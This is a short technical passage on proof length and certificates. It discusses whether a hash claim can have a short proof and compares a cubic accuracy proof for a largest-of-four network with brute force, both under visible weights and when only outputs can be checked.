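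The claim that no short certificate exists is more plausible for the statement that no 100-bit input hashes to 256 zeros. If we treat the outputs as random, the chance that at least one input does is about 2^−156, so the statement is almost certainly true. ARC would accept this reasoning, since it expects no explanation of a hash to do better than treating its outputs as random. But it is not a proof, and the only known way to get one is to try all 2^100 inputs.

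Counting sets no minimum length for such a proof, so a claim that it must be long would have to rest on computational hardness.

### A largest-of-four network

Gross and colleagues give a cubic proof that guarantees about 95% accuracy for a network trained to find the largest of four numbers, so the claim that nothing much shorter than brute force can certify the network's accuracy is false for a guarantee at that level. Brute force is still the best available proof of the exact accuracy, but that doesn't show that a shorter one is impossible.

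The network's weights already describe its function in far fewer bits than the truth table, so the count of all functions with the same possible inputs and outputs is irrelevant here.

The answer changes if the weights are hidden. A checker that sees only the outputs has to look up at least 95% of the rows to prove 95% accuracy, however simple the underlying rule is.
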